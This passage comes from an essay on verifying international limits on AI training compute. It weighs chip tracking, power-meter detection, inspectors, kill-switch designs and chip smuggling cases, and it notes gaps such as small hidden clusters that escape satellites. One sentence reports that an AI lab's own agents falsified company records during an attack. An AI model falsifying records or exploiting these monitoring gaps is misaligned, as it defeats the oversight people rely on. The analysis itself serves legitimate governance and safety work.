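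Public reports exposed the misuse of Section 702, and the draft could easily require similar ones. It lets the Director-General publish detailed information that may reduce the chance of extinction, but it doesn't require statistics on how many researchers officials questioned or how many chips they seized. Journalists and legislators in a democracy could use such figures to look for misuse. But publicity has limits, since the IAEA reported publicly on Iraq and the war still went ahead.

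Multilateral control offers the most hope in an authoritarian state, where foreigners may be the only people able to object to abuses, but they may have little reason to do so. The US government would care much more if China hid a data centre than if Chinese police used the research ban to arrest a troublesome professor. Interpol prohibits political cases, yet China obtained a wanted notice for the Uyghur activist Dolkun Isa that Interpol did not delete until 2018.

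The draft also lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews by foreigners to prevent misconduct. This would protect an American from a bullying Chinese interviewer, but a Chinese scientist with something to report would have to say it in front of a Chinese official.

International officials also need protection from governments. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, who had been trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. An international tribunal later ruled that his dismissal was unlawful, but he did not get his job back. MIRI's draft would protect a Director-General if one of the two powers wanted them removed, but not if both did.

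### Whether the public would accept these powers

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 55 percent of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Trust was highest in India, at 89 percent, and lowest in Greece, at 22 percent. In the United States, 44 percent trusted their government to do so and 47 percent did not. A new agency with powers over AI would start with reasonable public support in many countries and very little in others.

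The survey is less encouraging for an agreement run by the United States and China. A median of 37 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 27 percent trusted China. The median was 53 percent for the European Union, which would have no vote on MIRI's Council. People in Brazil or Kenya might accept inspections by their own officials but still object to rules that two foreign powers could change without them.

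Some people distrust regulators because they expect them to do too little, rather than to abuse their powers. Another Pew survey from 2025 found that 58 percent of American adults worried more that their government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. Both surveys came before the order against Fable 5, and neither asked about registers of researchers or bans on publication. Support for regulation could fall once people learned that it included such measures.

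Such answers are evidence of whether people would see the powers as legitimate, which affects how willingly they would obey and report violations. But they don't reliably indicate whether the powers would be safe. Before 2013, few Americans knew that the government was collecting their telephone records, so their trust in it at the time could not have reflected this.

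## Whether technical verification can replace trust

Wagman and other advocates of verification would answer these doubts about companies, armies and officials with checks reliable enough that nobody has to depend on anyone else's honesty. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to what another has done.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that operators did the work they declared, that the rules allow this work, that known data centres did no other large jobs, and that nobody has a large cluster hidden elsewhere. A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching a violation of any of the first three kinds but only a 30 percent chance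 of finding a hidden cluster, a cheat would hide a cluster, and the agreement would have only about a 30 percent chance of detecting the violation.

Baker and colleagues therefore want six separate layers of checks: security features in chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Suppose each layer caught 40 percent of violations. If they were fully independent, the six together would catch about 95 percent:

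1 − (1 − 0.4)^6 ≈ 0.95

The result of this calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the methods are independent. If a government's engineers are loyal or frightened, both whistleblowing and interviews become less effective, so the true figure could be much lower.

### Following chips from the factory

To track new chips, inspectors would record each one as the factory makes it and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Afterwards they would check random samples until the owner destroyed the chips. The chance of noticing that some have gone is:

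1 − (1 − share of chips missing)^(number of chips checked)

If an owner had secretly sold 1,000 of 100,000 registered chips, an inspector who checked for 300 randomly chosen chips from the register would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner had sold only 100, the inspector would have to check for about 3,000 to have the same chance. Sampling works only for chips in the register, so everyone has to trust the factory's staff to record every chip they make. Barnett also mentions the speculative possibility of making AI chips without enormous factories, which would make tracking far harder.

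American export controls are the closest thing to a test of chip tracking. They have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but *5G CATS* (2026) points out that they do not verify where chips end up. Nvidia chips worth an estimated $1 billion reportedly reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with shipping Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. On 1 October 2026, the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business in California, over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly took the same route with false paperwork. In both cases, investigators used shipping and payment records to reconstruct the route months or years after the shipments.

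In November the United States began to require licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The first four had become the world's third-, fourth-, fifth- and eighth-largest importers of AI chips, McGuire says in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. He approves of the requirement but expects smugglers to move elsewhere. A global limit would help by leaving fewer places outside the rules.

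The factories have also been less secure than their small number suggests. According to McGuire, Chinese companies have illicitly had millions of chips made at TSMC. A Biden-era rule should have stopped unapproved firms from having AI chips made there without a licence, but it had not taken effect and the Commerce Department was not enforcing it. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies get two-fifths of their AI computing power without smuggling, by renting chips through a gap in the rules. The new rule requires a licence for rentals above the equivalent of about 800 H100s, but it does not cover chips inside the United States.

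Most of these failures had little to do with technology. The United States had a powerful means of control and for long periods did not use it. Better tools could still help. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and what for, all of which could be in place in about a year. The Commerce Department, accredited auditors or the exporters could carry them out. I would not leave the checks to exporters alone, because an exporter that reports a problem may lose a customer.

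### Chips that nobody registered

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split enforcement into tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and keeping monitored chips within the rules. They think tracking new chips and controlling monitored ones should remain possible even if the permitted amount of computation falls, because there are few factories and an authority can always cut the power to a building it controls. They expect enforcement to fail first at finding hidden chips.

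Using data from Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten report that public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has identified the buildings that house just 15 percent of the total. Even after more tracing, Koopmanschap and Barten expect something like a million chips to remain unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000.

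Analysts find data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site equivalent to 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one equivalent to 100 fits in a 12-metre container. A program that searches satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

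The 10,000-chip boundary comes from one analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But the boundary holds only if nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

They also compared eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. These include MIRI's draft, the report by Baker and colleagues, an earlier MIRI survey called *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), and *Verification for International AI Governance*. Miotti, Anthony Aguirre, Ananthi Al Ramiah and Akash Wasil led or wrote the others. The table counts the kinds of method in each proposal but doesn't assess their quality.

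| Proposal | Ways to control known chips (of 15) | Ways to find hidden chips (of 8) | Includes kill-switches | Bans training above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 6 | 0 | No | 10^25 FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | 11 | 6 | Yes | 10^24 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 5 | 3 | Yes | 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 5 | 0 | Yes | 10^27 FLOP |
| Wasil and colleagues | 2 | 4 | No | No figure |
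| *Verification for International AI Governance* | 9 | 5 | No | No figure |
| Baker and colleagues | 7 | 5 | No | No figure |
| Scher and Thiergart | 11 | 7 | Yes | No figure |

The size of the limit may matter most, because it determines how small a cluster inspectors have to find. If each chip performs 10^15 FLOP per second, about 32 chips could exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP within a year. Exceeding a limit of 10^27 FLOP in the same time would take about 32,000 chips, and satellites should find a cluster of that size unless a government has worked to hide it. Under MIRI's limit, many of the clusters inspectors need to find would be far too small for satellites to recognise.

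Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because many small sites may be able to train a model together. Tracking is sensible for new chips, but for the millions already sold, governments would have to rely on old sales records and on people who know where the chips went.

### Inspectors and cameras

Inspectors could start work as soon as governments let them in. They would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed.

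Rival countries have to trust the inspectors to be thorough and to refuse bribes, while the host country has to trust them not to spy. In nuclear inspections, representatives of the host country always accompany the inspectors, which partly addresses the worry about spying. Cameras reduce the number of people on site, but someone has to confirm that the cameras can be trusted. A determined government can tamper with equipment that sits in its own buildings for years, so inspectors would have to remove randomly chosen devices and examine them.

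An inspector looking at a rack of working chips cannot see what they are computing. AI Frontiers suggests solving this by letting American and Chinese inspectors into the offices of leading AI companies, where they could read messages, work logs, code and records of chip use but not change anything. This might let them enforce quite detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research by themselves. The companies already have the necessary monitoring systems. But inspectors would depend on company records, and OpenAI's own agents falsified some of these during the Hugging Face attack. Companies would also have inspectors from a rival country reading their code.

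Whistleblower programmes and interviews are also nearly ready to use. Baker and colleagues think the value of both depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Better lie detection might improve interviews, but they warn that officials could abuse it.

### Power meters, network taps and repeated runs

Inspectors could also audit computing power much as accountants audit money. The operator declares each job, inspectors estimate how much computation it should have taken, and they compare the total with the chip activity that sensors record. If too much of that activity is unexplained, somebody has probably run undeclared jobs.

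MIRI's limit would require this accounting to be very precise. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 278,000 chip-hours, and a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. An error of 4 percent would be enough to hide a forbidden run there, or 0.4 percent in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and one of the researchers who want factories to make only inference chips, is more optimistic because he is considering a much larger violation. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, he estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A training run that large would be very hard to disguise as another use of the chips. He and MIRI can both be right about the instruments, because he wants them to stop models that surpass today's best, while MIRI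 wants them to stop models weaker than many that already exist.

Research published in October suggests that inspectors may be able to recognise training directly. Chips that train a model together repeat the same steps many times, so the power they draw has a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a meter outside the chips can detect this rhythm when an operator has declared only inference. Within a day, the meter caught most attempts to conceal a long training run. Two years earlier, Scher and Thiergart thought this kind of detection would probably be difficult against a determined state.

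A one-day delay is just about short enough to stop a site with 10,000 chips from passing MIRI's limit, but far too long for a site with 100,000. The result is encouraging, but governments would want to see it hold up against a rival's best engineers before relying on it for their security.

Network taps would copy a random sample of the data that passes between chips, so inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough to send out a chatbot's answers but too slow for large groups of chips to train a model together. Nobody would need to read the company's code. But a single group of 128 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 90 days, so the method suits a higher limit than MIRI's.

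For inspectors to re-run declared training, the operator has to save copies of the model at many points during the training. Inspectors choose a few copies at random, repeat the calculation from each one to the next saved copy, and check whether the results roughly match. A dishonest operator might be able to invent a record that passes, and researchers are still developing tests to detect such fakes.

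The instruments need checking too. A rival could build a hidden spying function into a power meter or network tap, and the host could interfere with its readings. Baker and colleagues recommend simple public designs that every country uses, with both sides inspecting the factories and dismantling random samples. This would be an improvement because both sides would rely on a process they can watch instead of on one supplier. Each side would still need engineers good enough to detect tampering by the other.

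### Controls built into chips

Chips themselves offer the most detailed view of a computation. "Secure boot" is meant to let a chip run only approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate recording which code and data produced each result. A stricter version of the software would block forbidden work. The company that designed the chip normally approves the software, though Baker and colleagues think it could hand this authority to inspectors.

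China would have to trust that the American company that designed the chips had not hidden a weakness in them, and the United States would have to trust that Chinese engineers with physical access to the chips had not found one. Past security failures give both countries reason for caution. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification, and Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's related security technologies. However, iPhones have become much harder to break into since the early 2010s.

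Companies can fix some weaknesses with a software update, but usually not a flaw in the hardware. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They see more promise, at least at first, in separate devices attached to existing chips, because engineers could design these for security without slowing the chips down.

### How much is ready

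| Method | What exists | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Decades of practice in nuclear arms control | None, once governments allow access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Precedents in other fields | Short |
| Checks on exported chips | Sales records and export law | About one year, according to Avellar and Grunewald |
| Secure devices attached to chips | Proposed designs | Under two years to design and test one version, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 2024, and then time to install it |
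| Power meters and network taps | Research results and ordinary sensors | No firm date; both sides still need designs they trust |
| Re-running declared work | Partial methods | Probably years, since it needs computers that both sides trust |
| Controls built into chips | Early versions in current chips | Probably the longest, and may require new chips |

The UK's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined to try one of the more advanced methods, testing a model without exposing confidential material. Everyone involved wanted the trial to succeed, so it shows that the method can work between partners but is little evidence of how it would stand up to a hostile government.

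Scher and Thiergart concluded in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research. After his group's paper appeared in October 2026, Fithian said that the tools "are still being developed" and would probably take some time to become solid. If governments signed an agreement next year, they would rely mostly on inspectors, cameras and informers.

### Three ways to stop a chip

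Some designs go beyond detecting forbidden work and would physically prevent it. They differ in how much they leave to somebody's discretion.

MIRI's draft requires the most trust, because the Executive Council could choose which chips to switch off remotely. The United States and China would presumably have to agree on every shutdown, which protects American and Chinese owners fairly well but gives an owner in India much less protection. Everyone would also have to trust the Council to keep hackers out of the shutdown system. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification tool that can also be used to punish, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

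In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes that industrial AI hardware should stop working unless it receives three digital signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work on every device, so nobody could authorize one machine without authorizing all of them. Buterin sees this as a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. He would turn to it only if making people legally liable for harm was not enough.

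Buterin's scheme would rule out an exempt laboratory like MAGIC and make it difficult for an army to get special treatment. Of the three designs, only this one directly addresses Yudkowsky's worry about one country using a moratorium to get ahead. But any one signatory could stop nearly all the world's large AI systems, including those in hospitals, and might threaten to do so to get something it wanted. A well-meaning signatory might also hesitate for too long because refusing would do so much harm. The scheme would not affect chips made without the control, so governments would have to find and retire those.

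More than two dozen researchers proposed the hardwired pause, in which factories would make only inference chips, to stop frontier training for about ten years. The chips would restrict certain operations that training needs. People would make most of the discretionary decisions before a chip left the factory, because after that it would not need a weekly signature or a remote switch.

The authority would still have to choose which models the chips could run. If an approved model proved dangerous after factories had built it into millions of chips, officials would have to find and unplug those chips, since software could not change the model. Mint also suggests that governments might set up international "scientific preserves", where scientists could use chips capable of training for declared and open research. Somebody would have to decide who got these exemptions.

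The older chips would remain a problem until their owners retired them. Fithian expects to find most of them through sales and tax records, because a business that buys $10 million of computers will report the purchase to reduce its tax bill. This method would work well for commercial chips but poorly for a secret military cluster. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, the Spanish version of the Mint article, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that an evader using a single computer might be impossible to detect. They warn in Mint that countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips, and that the companies with approved models could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators prevented it.

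| Design | What the authority decides | Whether it can favour one party | Whether it can stop chips after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Which chips to switch off, and when | Yes, if both powers agree | Yes |
| Buterin's signatures | Whether all the chips keep running | Hardly at all | Yes, but only all together |
| The hardwired pause | What factories make, which models to approve, and who may use a preserve | Yes, when choosing models or granting access to a preserve | Only by finding them and cutting the power |

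### Inspecting a secret without learning it

To check a training run thoroughly, inspectors need its code, its data and the model's weights, which a spy would also want. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. The conflict between inspection and secrecy is greatest at military sites, which governments are least willing to open.

Engineers have two main ways to help inspectors test a model while protecting its operator's secrets. One is Confidential Computing, which lets inspectors and the operator put encrypted information into a chip and allows only a program they have both approved to use it. Inspectors might learn whether a model passed a test without ever seeing the model. The other is a small computing cluster that both sides guard. Inspectors would supply and run the machines in one room, while the operator would control everything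 around the room, block radio signals and check people as they left. Inspectors could then test the operator's secret material and take out little more than the result.

Giving inspectors only a pass or fail result for each test should work well against the theft of models. One terabyte of weights is eight trillion bits, and each result is a single bit. If inspectors stole one bit of the weights with every test and ran 1,000 tests a day, they would need about 22 million years to copy the model.

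Military secrets are often much smaller. One bit is enough to reveal whether a supercomputer is working on a new submarine, and its busy periods might hint at a coming operation. Privacy-preserving methods would therefore reassure companies more than militaries. But governments have sometimes accepted this kind of exposure. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though the information could have helped to plan an attack.

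The verification methods that are ready now, such as having inspectors read a company's code and messages, expose the most confidential information. The methods that would protect secrets best still depend on chips or clusters that rivals have no good reason to trust. A government that wants an agreement in the next few years would therefore have to accept more spying than one that could wait.

### After an alarm

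Even very good instruments would produce false alarms. Suppose inspectors monitored 1,000 large data centres, and each had a 1 percent chance of setting off a false alarm in any month. There would be about 120 false alarms a year. If one owner cheated during that year and the system caught it, officials would have to work out which of the roughly 121 alarms was genuine.

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to a suspected violation in stages. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation and investigate, then demand closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown, and perhaps impose a partial penalty. Each stage depends on people being willing to act, and the suspected party may have a say in the decision, as the United States and China would under MIRI's draft. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze what would happen after a violation is detected.

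Verification can largely remove a government's need to believe its rival's promises. The government instead has to rely on the people who build and maintain the equipment, whoever holds the keys that approve software or stop chips, and officials who must take an alarm seriously without overreacting to it. I think this is usually a good exchange, because two rivals can examine a power meter together, which they can't do with each other's intentions. But inspecting the meter doesn't show how officials will respond to an alarm, and the history of export controls suggests that a government may leave a known gap open for years when closing it is expensive.

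The officials may also have less time than they expect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that verification supports an agreement only if each country can act in time when the other secretly advances. Its example is a pause by the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres. If both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, a secret project can match the most advanced AI from before the pause more quickly every year. If the available computing power doubled annually, a project that needed 320 days at the start of the pause would need ten at the end. Also stopping the production of chips capable of training AI would avoid most of that growth, though better training methods would still shorten the time.
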